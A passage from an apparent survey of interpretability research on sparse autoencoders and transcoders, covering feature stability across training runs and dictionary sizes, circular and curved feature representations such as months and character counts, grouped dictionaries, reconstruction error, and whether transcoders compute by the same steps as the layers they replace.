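An unstable feature might be noise, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe something real. For example, three arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane can describe any point in it by combining at most two of them with positive strengths. The same arrows turned by 60 degrees can too, but no arrow in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any arrow in the other. Two runs that learned these sets would share no features, even though both sets describe the same plane.

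Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data to show that this can happen. They used 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in generic directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The learned directions for those 20 still occupied similar subspaces from run to run. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so these data violate the separation assumption of the uniqueness theorems.

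In GPT-2, a classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features from their directions worked almost as well on another run. The main axes of one run's unstable features captured nearly as much of a second run's unstable features as the second run's own axes did. Both results suggest that unstable features lie in the same region across runs.

However, that region is large. The unstable directions spread over about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable ones. Any 450-dimensional subspace would contain more than half the squared length of a typical random vector. The experiment is better evidence for a shared region than for why particular features are unstable, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

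A result from Lim and colleagues also doesn't quite fit the idea. They measured each feature's crowding, meaning its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, and found that crowded features were more stable. They had expected the opposite, because different runs could divide a crowded region differently. Perhaps many runs learn several features for the same important topics, while isolated features depend more on the starting weights.

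Crowding is useful in practice because measuring it takes only one run. Combined with five other simple statistics, such as how often and how strongly a feature fires, it ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. Ranking by how often a feature fires alone was right only 61% of the time.

### Raising agreement with a weight penalty

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make runs agree by penalizing the squared size of the SAE's weights. They fixed the decoder directions at length 1, so the penalty in effect applied to the encoder. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live features common to three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

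However, with 40 active features, only 1,699 of the dictionary's 16,384 features survived, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Of the 300 surviving features that Jedryszek and Crook sampled, 115 had no valid explanation, while all 300 from the ordinary SAE had one. Among features with explanations, steering succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary SAE.

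Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from shrinking the dictionary, but they didn't compare the smaller dictionary with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 features. The agreement they started from was also unusually low. Lim and colleagues, using 8,192 features with 64 active on the same layer of the same model, found that 64% of features had a match in both other seeds. Training length may explain some of the gap. In Lim and colleagues' runs, 15% of the features they could classify were stable after 50 million tokens, and 76% were stable after a billion.

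Pooling features from several runs avoids losing them. Gerasimov and colleagues merged near-duplicate features from different runs, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary TopK SAE and explained nearly as much variance. However, this method requires training several SAEs first, and some features became less stable during the final training.

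### Larger dictionaries and feature splitting

Dictionaries of different sizes also disagree because the larger one must contain features that the smaller one lacks. Bricken and colleagues described a feature that fires on base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. If it continued indefinitely, every dictionary size would give a different set of features, and there would be no special reason to treat any one set as the model's own.

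In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They define canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into others).

Their first method, stitching, inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE counts it twice. They then replace the smaller SAE's overlapping features with the larger SAE's versions.

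Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity as a guide. Adding features from the larger SAE that had no counterpart above 0.7 in the smaller one generally improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which shows that the small dictionaries were incomplete. The 1,536-feature SAE had 657 such features relative to the 768-feature one, including a feature for "make sure" whose nearest neighbours had cosines of about 0.3. By adding the new features and then swapping the overlapping ones, the researchers could move from 768 features to 12,288, with lower error on average at each stage.

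Some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in the smaller one, which simple splitting wouldn't produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Six features can represent three colours and three shapes, with two active for a blue square. A larger dictionary could instead have nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one at a time. A sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary, although its "blue square" feature adds no new information.

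To look for such combinations, they trained a meta-SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE describes each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. The meta-SAE's directions also resembled the features of an SAE with 3,072 features, so the larger dictionary's features seem to be combinations of the smaller one's.

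Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and advise choosing the size that suits the task. The evidence against atomic features is weaker than the evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a large part of the Einstein direction could be specific to Einstein. The Einstein feature could also be atomic and still lie near the model's features for science and Germany because the topics are related.

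### Features that persist

Peng and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. If their recovery principle holds, larger dictionaries should keep the common features that smaller ones learn and add rarer ones. They tested this with TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on embeddings of about 90 million texts. The embeddings came from Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b.

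When Peng and colleagues matched features by their directions, 73% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they matched features by their strengths instead, the figures were 60% and 66%.

They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, such as Wikipedia-based datasets and datasets from other sources. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26% and 59% of their features. As a baseline, they ran principal component analysis on the same collections, and its directions matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%. Similar data alone evidently isn't enough to make a method of this kind find the same directions in different collections. However, some pairs of collections had datasets in common, and principal components are unstable because two with nearly equal variance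 can rotate into each other after a small change in the data.

One prediction is that parent features lost through splitting in medium-sized dictionaries return in larger ones. Peng and colleagues looked for a feature that fires on any word beginning with "a". For the Gemini embeddings, the table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning on which the best candidate feature fired.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
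|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The general feature largely broke up at a dictionary size of 2,048 and was back at 131,072. On average, the two largest dictionaries were also best at detecting both broad and narrow categories of word beginnings, places and biological species. But the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that splitting may come mainly from too few active features rather than too few features in total.

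### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared dictionaries in opposite directions. Leask and colleagues started with a larger dictionary and found features that a smaller one lacked, while Peng and colleagues started with a smaller dictionary and found that most of its features survived in larger ones. These findings are compatible, and the recovery principle predicts both.

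The numbers for different seeds are also closer than they look. Peng and colleagues trained extra Gemini dictionaries with new seeds:

| Dictionary size | Matched in another seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

The headline figure of about 70% comes from a fairly small dictionary. At 32,768 features, the two seeds had 54.5% of their features in common, not far from the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found at that size with a stricter definition. As the dictionary grows, the number of reproducible features rises, but their share of the total falls.

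How often a feature fires explains much of whether independently trained dictionaries agree on it. In Peng and colleagues' dictionaries of 16,384 features or more, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one between 80% and 92% of the time. Stable features were also more common in GPT-2. Larger dictionaries add mostly rare features, which tend to differ between runs. However, Paulo and Belrose found a sizeable group of unmatched features that fired often.

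The number of active features is a more serious complication. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold, but the average number of active features only rose from 35 to 44. Peng and colleagues raised this number from 32 to 128. That increase doesn't explain why most features persisted, because when they retrained the 4,096-feature dictionaries with 128 active features and compared them with the same larger dictionaries as before, 59% of the Gemini features and 64% of the Nemotron features still had a match in every larger dictionary. The difference in active features may explain why the two groups disagree about whether large dictionaries contain atomic features.

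Peng and colleagues argue that a dictionary with too few active features learns blends, so the "Einstein" feature might combine a direction for Einstein with a more general direction for scientists. They also found blends in small dictionaries, such as a feature in the 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary that fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary represented these separately. Leask and colleagues have the opposite interpretation, in which the larger dictionary holds the combinations. A meta-SAE can't show which interpretation is right, because a direction that two features share will look like a component of both in either case.

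Allowing more active features should reduce the blending, but it also lowers agreement between seeds. In GPT-2, the stable share fell from 62% to 50% as the number of active features rose from 32 to 80. In Lim and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-70M, it fell from 64% with 64 active features to 3% with 256. A code with 256 terms is guaranteed to be unique only if every set of 512 directions is linearly independent, and 512 is the most that can be independent in that layer, which has 512 dimensions. Nearly four fifths of the features in those SAEs were also dead or almost never fired. Nobody knows the right number of active features for a real model, so researchers can't easily tell when they have moved from too few to too many.

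The largest remaining difference is that an embedding summarises a whole text for search or comparison, while a residual stream holds information about one token for later layers to use. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports a small comparison in a model trained on molecules, where some features persisted when the dictionary doubled in size. In layer 1, over 80% of the smaller dictionary's features had a counterpart in the larger one with a cosine above 0.9, but in the deeper layers only 55 to 65% did.

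## Features that are not single directions, and what reconstruction leaves out

Two dictionaries can divide the same subspace differently, as we would expect if some true features are not single directions. The month of the year is probably one such feature. December comes just before January, so the months form a cycle. No single strength can place every month next to its neighbours, but the two coordinates of a point on a circle can. Each month then has its own direction in a plane, and neither axis of the plane means much without the other.

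### Days on a circle, characters on a curve

In 2024, Joshua Engels and others found such circles for the days of the week and the months in Mistral and Llama models. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows the same circles in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. Moving an activation around a circle changed the model's probabilities for the names of days or months. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found curves for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. When they gradually moved an activation from the average activation for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

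The most detailed case comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how the model decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model must track the number of characters since the last line break, although its input is only tokens.

The researchers averaged the residual stream after the second layer for each number of characters in the line, from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten respond to positions on this curve. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, another between 45 and 65, and two or three are active at a time. In a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, they replaced the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model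 broke the line.

A linear probe can also read the count from the residual stream almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, but the model stores the count along a curve rather than a single direction. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which 150 well-separated points would need activations of very different lengths, and 150 perpendicular directions, which would use more dimensions than necessary.

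The curve also lets the model detect when the current count is close to the line width, which a straight line would not. One attention head applies a matrix that rotates the curve for the count onto a similar curve for the width, with a small offset, so the head attends to the previous line break when the count is slightly below the width. If each quantity were a single number, the head could only multiply the two, and the product would keep rising without marking the boundary.

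T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports a similar pattern in open models, with SAE features that each respond most strongly at one position in the line and less on either side. The automatic labels often did not describe the features' role in counting.

### What a circle costs a dictionary

Suppose a true feature can be any point on the unit circle, and a dictionary covers the circle with $n$ evenly spaced directions, only one of which may be active. The hardest points lie midway between two directions, at an angle of $\pi/n$ from each. The best multiple of either direction still misses such a point by

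$$\sin(\pi/n),$$

which is 0.38 for 8 directions and 0.10 for 32. Halving the error takes about twice as many directions. But if two may be active at once, four directions, plus and minus each axis, reproduce every point exactly.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. Let a feature have length $t$ and fill at least a patch of the sphere in a $d$-dimensional subspace. If only $k$ directions may be active for it, with $k$ smaller than $d$, a dictionary whose worst error is $\varepsilon$ needs at least

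$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $C$ doesn't depend on the error. For a circle with one active direction, the exponent is 1. For a six-dimensional feature with one active direction it is 5, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 32. The character count is much cheaper than this, because it is a thin curve in its six dimensions and doesn't fill a patch of the sphere.

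Allowing more active features does not fully solve the problem, because Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that adding directions lowers an L1-penalized loss even when the axes are enough. For example, if the dictionary is the two axes and the loss is half the squared error plus 0.1 times the L1 norm, the best code for the point (0.71, 0.71) shrinks both strengths from 0.71 to 0.61, for a loss of 0.131. If we add a third direction along the diagonal, a single strength of 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.095. Any new direction in the plane lowers the loss on some arc of the circle and raises it nowhere else, so the average loss falls.

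The proof assumes the best possible code for each input and covers only the L1 penalty. TopK has no such penalty, but a tight limit on how many directions each input can use can also spread a feature across many directions. In artificial data with 16-dimensional features, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the TopK directions responsible for 90% of the squared contributions within one feature's subspace. They found about 32 when each input could use 64 directions, and about 647 when it could use 32. For four-dimensional features, the number stayed near eight.

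Features that an SAE uses to represent a common curve are not available for anything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled how an SAE would best divide its features between common curves and rare properties. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features used so many of them on a single common curve that it found only 3 million true features.

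This happens only if each extra feature keeps slightly reducing the loss on the curve. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of radius 1, dozens of features were useful. When the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, improvement stopped at about two features per dimension, presumably one for each direction along each axis. Varying distance is probably more realistic, since true features vary in strength, but they leave open which case applies to real SAEs.

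### The region where a feature fires

The encoder may be why extra directions stopped helping. Dalili and Mahdavi's argument applies separately at each distance from the centre, so it should still hold for a mixture of distances. But a real encoder can't produce the best code for every input. A ReLU feature fires wherever a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a threshold, which in a plane means on one side of a straight line. It therefore can't cover a fixed slice of the circle unless the distance is constant. With a threshold of 0.92, for example, the feature fires within 23 degrees of its direction at distance 1, within 63 degrees at distance 2, and never at distance 0.5.

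Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, make a general argument of this kind. Each type of encoder allows only certain shapes for the region where a feature fires, so a feature can match a concept exactly only if the concept's activations have a suitable shape:

- ReLU and JumpReLU features fire on one side of a flat boundary. They suit concepts that such a boundary separates from everything else. Different concepts can use different numbers of features.
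- A TopK feature fires where its pre-activation is among the largest. If only one feature may be active and there are no biases, this region is a wedge around the feature's direction, whatever the distance. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in angle, but the fixed number of active features suits concepts that all have the same dimension.

A model might use small strengths along a direction for one property and large strengths for another. No ReLU feature could pick out the first property alone, because any half-space that contains the small strengths also contains either the large ones or zero. TopK is poorly suited to a mixture of one-dimensional concepts and circles.

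Hindupur and colleagues report that, in both artificial data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts whose shapes they were not suited to. They also designed an encoder, SpaDE, for concepts that vary in dimension and have curved boundaries, and report that it found concepts the others missed. The reconstruction may still include a missed concept, because several features can reproduce it together even if none of them fires only for that concept.

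### Many directions for one curve

Bhalla and colleagues tested how five types of SAE divide up curves in Llama 3.1 8B. For each curve, they added features one by one and measured how much of the curve's variance the features explained. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of features passed the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so the SAEs were not using a small set of axes. The SAEs also did not simply assign one feature to each stretch of the curve. On the curve for calendar years, most SAEs had some features that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

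Gurnee and colleagues argue that the ten character-count features give a true account of the model's representation, but one that carries a "complexity tax". The comparison between count and line width is a single rotation when described geometrically, but describing it with features requires a long list of links between two families of features.

The evidence suggests that the ten features describe this curve well. Their reconstruction follows it closely, with slight kinks near the feature directions, and dictionaries of different sizes divide the curve in nearly the same way. The features also led the researchers to the curve. They had first tried probes and interventions without features and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

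Eight evenly spaced directions can describe a circle, but they describe it equally well if we turn them all by 22.5 degrees, so which feature fires depends on the dictionary as well as the model. From an active "early summer" feature, we could infer roughly where the activation lies on the circle, but not that the model has a separate unit for early summer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the character-count features agree between dictionaries because the curve naturally starts at the beginning of the line.

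The uniqueness theorem of Nelson and colleagues doesn't cover features that together trace a curve, a case they considered pathological. Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of character count looks like a real example. Changing one feature alone can also push an activation off the curve to a point that represents no count, which makes interventions less straightforward. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is one reason steering with single features is unreliable.

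A description that uses many directions can therefore locate an activation accurately but mislead a reader who treats each direction as a separate part of the model. The reader also needs to know which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues looked for these groups by fitting a statistical model of which features fire together and which exclude one another. This method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Similarity between decoder directions did not reveal the groups they tested. They regard the method as a workaround, since many features respond to several things and blur the pattern.

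### Learning groups from the start

Dalili and Mahdavi instead build the dictionary from groups, each with several encoder and decoder directions. The encoder computes a small vector of strengths for each group, keeps the groups with the longest vectors, and sets the rest to zero. Strengths within an active group can have either sign, and there is no penalty for using several at once. A separate penalty encourages each group to use only as many dimensions as it needs.

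They compared this design with three types of SAE on GPT-2 Small. All the dictionaries had 24,576 directions and about 120 active strengths per token. The grouped dictionary's directions were in 4,096 groups of six. The table's middle column gives the best SAE result for each measure.

| Measure | Best SAE | Grouped dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter features fully absorbed | 21.4% | 8.7% |
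| Average absorption in families such as months or colours | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy at telling members of a family apart | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability | 88.4% | 83.2% |
| Loss recovered | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The third measure uses either one group of six directions or up to six SAE features to identify, for instance, which weekday a text mentions. The grouped dictionary does much better on this measure, but its reconstruction is also much worse. The small gap in loss recovered means that it increased the model's loss about four times as much as the best SAE did.

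The groups also affect the model's output. In Mistral 7B, removing the part of an activation in the month group's subspace reduced the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%. Removing the parts in control groups' subspaces hardly changed it.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, applied three versions of the same idea to vision models. On artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, the group that best detected each shape explained 93 to 97% of its variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This test was favourable because the data had exactly the structure that the groups are designed to capture. In real vision models, Fel and colleagues found that most groups used two to four dimensions and that groups described the activations more compactly than single directions did. They also found that the curve detectors in Inception v1 all read from one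 continuous curve.

Groups remove one ambiguity but introduce another, because we can rotate the directions within a group, adjust the encoder to match, and get exactly the same reconstructions. The subspace may be meaningful even if the individual directions are not, and Dalili and Mahdavi often had to inspect groups by hand to interpret them. Groups would also complicate the links between transcoder features. The single fixed weight between two features would become a table of 36 numbers between two groups of six, and whether a group is active would depend on the length of a vector instead of a sum of contributions.

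### Hierarchies and neighbouring patches

Hierarchical concepts need a different change to the autoencoder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) starts from evidence that parent and child concepts tend to have perpendicular directions, while siblings can overlap. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "dog" is (0, 1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 0.8, 0.6). One unit of animal plus two of dog gives the activation (1, 2, 0). If each encoder direction equals its decoder direction, the pre-activations for animal, dog and cat are 1, 2 and 1.6. TopK with two active features therefore selects dog and cat, and misses animal.

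Costa and colleagues use matching pursuit, which picks dog first and subtracts two units of it, leaving (1, 0, 0). The pre-activation for cat is now zero, so the method picks animal next, and the code is exact. They report that, on artificial trees of concepts, only this method preserved both the overlap between siblings and the separation between levels. It evidently doesn't suit every hierarchy, since it recovered the true features poorly in *SynthSAEBench*, whose data also contain many parent and child features.

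A concept can also fragment across several features even when a single direction can represent it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* studies vision models that divide an image into patches. A lawn covers many neighbouring patches, but an SAE encodes each patch separately, and shuffling the patches would not change its loss. Training therefore doesn't favour one "grass" feature for the whole lawn over several that each cover scattered pieces. The paper's remedy, Spatial-SAE, still uses single directions. It predicts part of each patch's code from the neighbouring patches, penalises differences between neighbouring patches in that part, and uses a second set of features for local detail.

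Spatial-SAE improved concept recovery in 288 of 300 artificial settings. On the vision model DINOv2 with TopK, it raised the score for detecting labelled objects and regions, measured relative to a linear probe, from 57.5 to 65.4. Reconstruction got worse, mainly for fine detail that changes from one patch to the next. These results suggest that curved features don't explain all fragmentation, though this may not hold for text, which lacks the spatial regularity of images.

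### What the reconstruction leaves out

Assuming the wrong shape for a feature can also leave an error in the reconstruction that relabelling the feature cannot fix. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined this error in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 by fitting a matrix to predict the error vector from the original activation. On new text, the matrix explained 15 to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A linear function of the activation predicted the error's squared length even better, usually explaining 70 to 95% of its variance.

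Missing features could cause the part of the reconstruction error that is linearly predictable from the activation. Suppose an activation is $z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are perpendicular, and the dictionary contains only $a_1$. The error is then $z_2 a_2$, which a fixed matrix can extract by projecting the activation onto $a_2$. A larger dictionary could learn $a_2$ and remove the error.

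A feature that lies on a curve can leave a reconstruction error that is hard to predict linearly from the activation. For example, if eight directions cover a circle and only one is active at a time, the error switches from one side of the active direction to the other eight times around the circle. The best matrix applied to the activation predicts only about 5% of the error's variance.

Engels and colleagues found that, in middle layers, the part of the error that a matrix couldn't predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, if the number of active features was fixed. It shrank when more features could be active. This fits the circle example, where a second active direction can remove the error. But the error on a circle also falls as directions are added to the dictionary, even if only one may be active, so curves could explain why the unpredictable error barely changed only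 if larger dictionaries used their extra features for other things. Noise in the activations, or an encoder that picks the wrong features, could also leave unpredictable errors. Engels and colleagues tested the encoder's contribution by searching for a better code for each activation, which reduced the unpredictable error only slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more.

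SAEs trained on the unpredictable part of the error reconstructed it less well than other SAEs reconstructed the predictable part, and their features were harder to interpret. The unpredictable part still affects the model's predictions, since each part increased the next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size. Some evidence also suggested that SAE errors were unusually harmful, because they increased the loss more than random changes of equal length. Follow-up studies found no such difference when they compared SAE errors with changes in the direction from one real activation to another.

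The newer designs still leave some reconstruction error. The grouped dictionary for GPT-2 and most versions of Spatial-SAE organised concepts better than ordinary SAEs but reconstructed activations less accurately. If the choice of feature shape explained most of the missing variance, we might have expected reconstruction to improve along with organisation. But these designs also changed how the dictionaries select features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape.

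Reconstruction error limits claims that something is absent more than claims that a feature contributed. If switching off a feature changes the model's answer, that feature contributed, however large the error. To say that nothing else contributed, or that the model did not represent some property on a prompt, we also need to know what the error contains. Attribution graphs therefore include errors as separate nodes. A larger dictionary may not help with the tokens that small SAEs reconstruct poorly, because Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs tend to fail on the same ones.

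## Whether the features match the model's own mechanism

A dictionary could have no reconstruction error and still misrepresent how the model works. Activations contain a lot of information that the model never uses, so a dictionary may describe that information instead of what the model computes. A transcoder may also produce the same outputs as an MLP by different steps.

### Structure in the data and structure in the model

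Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) argues that methods such as SAEs are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Its simplest example is a model that takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated. If every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve, the activations also lie on a curve. An SAE would use its features to describe that curve, although nothing in the model depends on it. Real text has a huge number of such regularities, and no model of limited size can use them all.

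A network's own computation can also produce structure that it never uses. Suppose ten ReLU neurons approximate $x^2$, and the next layer uses only the weighted sum that gives the approximation. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation then affects the output. An SAE's training objective does not favor that direction, because the next layer's weights determine it and the SAE is trained only on the neurons' activations.

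In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, sparsity favours a "blue square" feature whether later layers read the combination or read colour and shape separately, because the activations are the same in both cases. Finding the feature therefore doesn't show which of the two the later layers do.

Transcoders use some information about the computation, but a reader pointed out that this isn't enough, and Apollo Research agrees. If an MLP only rotates the plane that contains the curve, a transcoder can still learn one feature for each stretch of the curve and output that stretch rotated.

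Several replies to *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* recommend testing features by intervention, arguing that if changing a feature inside the model has the expected effect on the output, the model must be using it. Intervention can rule out directions that the model ignores, but it is worse at detecting features that divide the activation in the wrong places. In the example with $x$ and $y$, moving an activation from one stretch of the curve to another changes both numbers, so the output changes as expected even though the computation doesn't use the curve.

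Another reply is that the exact division into features may not matter, because we can add up the effects of "blue square" and "blue circle" to get the effect of "blue". On this view, a readable list of what the model represents would be very valuable anyway. Apollo Research answers that the same defence works for neurons, which reproduce the activation perfectly and can be combined into any direction. If we need information about later computation to find the right combinations, the activations alone weren't enough to find them.

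### An accurate imitation with the wrong steps

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) explains a risk that transcoders carry and SAEs don't. An SAE describes what an activation contains. If its features are readable and add up to the activation, the description is valid, though it may be an awkward starting point for explaining the next step. A transcoder models how a layer computes its output. It can have readable features and a low error on ordinary text, yet compute that output differently from the layer itself. It may then go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

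Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which a replacement computes its output by the same steps as the original. A transcoder can diverge only so far from the original steps, because it replaces only one layer and has to match that layer's output. Olah compares this to two sorting algorithms, which would probably have to be the same if their memory had to match after every operation. But a transcoder can still use a different mechanism within the single layer it replaces.

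To show this, Olah uses a larger version of the earlier absolute-value example, with two ReLU neurons for each coordinate of the input. In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained with a tanh penalty learns almost exactly the right features, two for each coordinate. Olah then replaces 5% of the inputs with copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learns an extra feature that fires on $p$ and outputs $p$, even though the original layer does not treat $p$ specially. The features for the first three coordinates also rotate so that they no longer fire on $p$.

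A simple feature of this kind has the strength

$$f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

and the decoder direction $(1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. On $p$, its strength is 1 and its output is exactly right. It does the work of three features, so it lowers the sparsity penalty without adding any error. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of two things, how often $p$ appeared and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

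We can tell the two mechanisms apart by changing the input slightly. If the first coordinate falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1). The memorising feature's strength falls to 0.9, so it outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). On these coordinates, the Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

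Each output depends only on its own input in the layer, but on all three inputs in the transcoder. Flattened into vectors, the two matrices have a dot product of 3 and lengths of $\sqrt{3}$ and 3, so their cosine similarity is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. This is higher than the 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured for a real transcoder, although the rank limit also lowers the measured value.

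Training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, which gives transcoders for language models many chances to memorise them. A feature for one passage may still match the language model's own mechanism, because language models also memorise some passages. We can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the language model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Training a transcoder to respond like the layer

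One possible remedy is Jacobian matching, which penalises the difference between the two Jacobians during training. Olah chose the Jacobian because a ReLU layer's Jacobian is the sum, over its active neurons, of each neuron's output weights times its input weights. It stays the same if we reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights. Across many inputs, it also shows which neurons are active together.

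Comparing the full matrices at every token would be extremely expensive, so Olah instead applies both to a random vector $v$ and compares the results. If the coordinates of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert^2 = \text{average over } v \text{ of } \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \rVert^2.$$

In the small example, if the first three coordinates change by $(1, -1, 0)$, the layer's output changes by the same amount, but the memorising feature's output doesn't change because the $1$ and $-1$ cancel in its sum. The penalty removed the memorising feature in Olah's experiment, although the features for the first three coordinates were still slightly rotated.

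An L1 penalty hardly affects a transcoder feature with a large encoder weight and a very negative bias, because the feature can have a steep slope while barely firing. For example, $\text{ReLU}(100x - 99.99)$ has a slope of 100 at $x = 1$ but a strength of only 0.01. Olah found that the tanh penalty, which is closer to counting active features, helps considerably.

A perfect match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one true feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian should have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the rest. A transcoder that copied all ten components would copy interference along with the mechanism. Olah presents this as preliminary, and the experiment covers one layer with a known answer.

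Some evidence from language models suggests that an extra training objective can help. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a "bridging loss" to make transcoder outputs work better with the model's other layers. Without it, the error in the hidden states stayed very low, but the model's predictions changed more when transcoder layers replaced some of the original ones. The effect was largest when transcoder layers replaced the final layers.

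### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom than an ordinary one, because its features can write to later layers without using anything those layers compute. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrate the problem with a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and the inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

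$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1),$$

$$n_3 = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad n_4 = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1).$$

One of the first two neurons outputs 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of the last two outputs 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second layer has a single neuron, $\text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 + n_3 + n_4 - 1)$, which outputs 1 only if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$.

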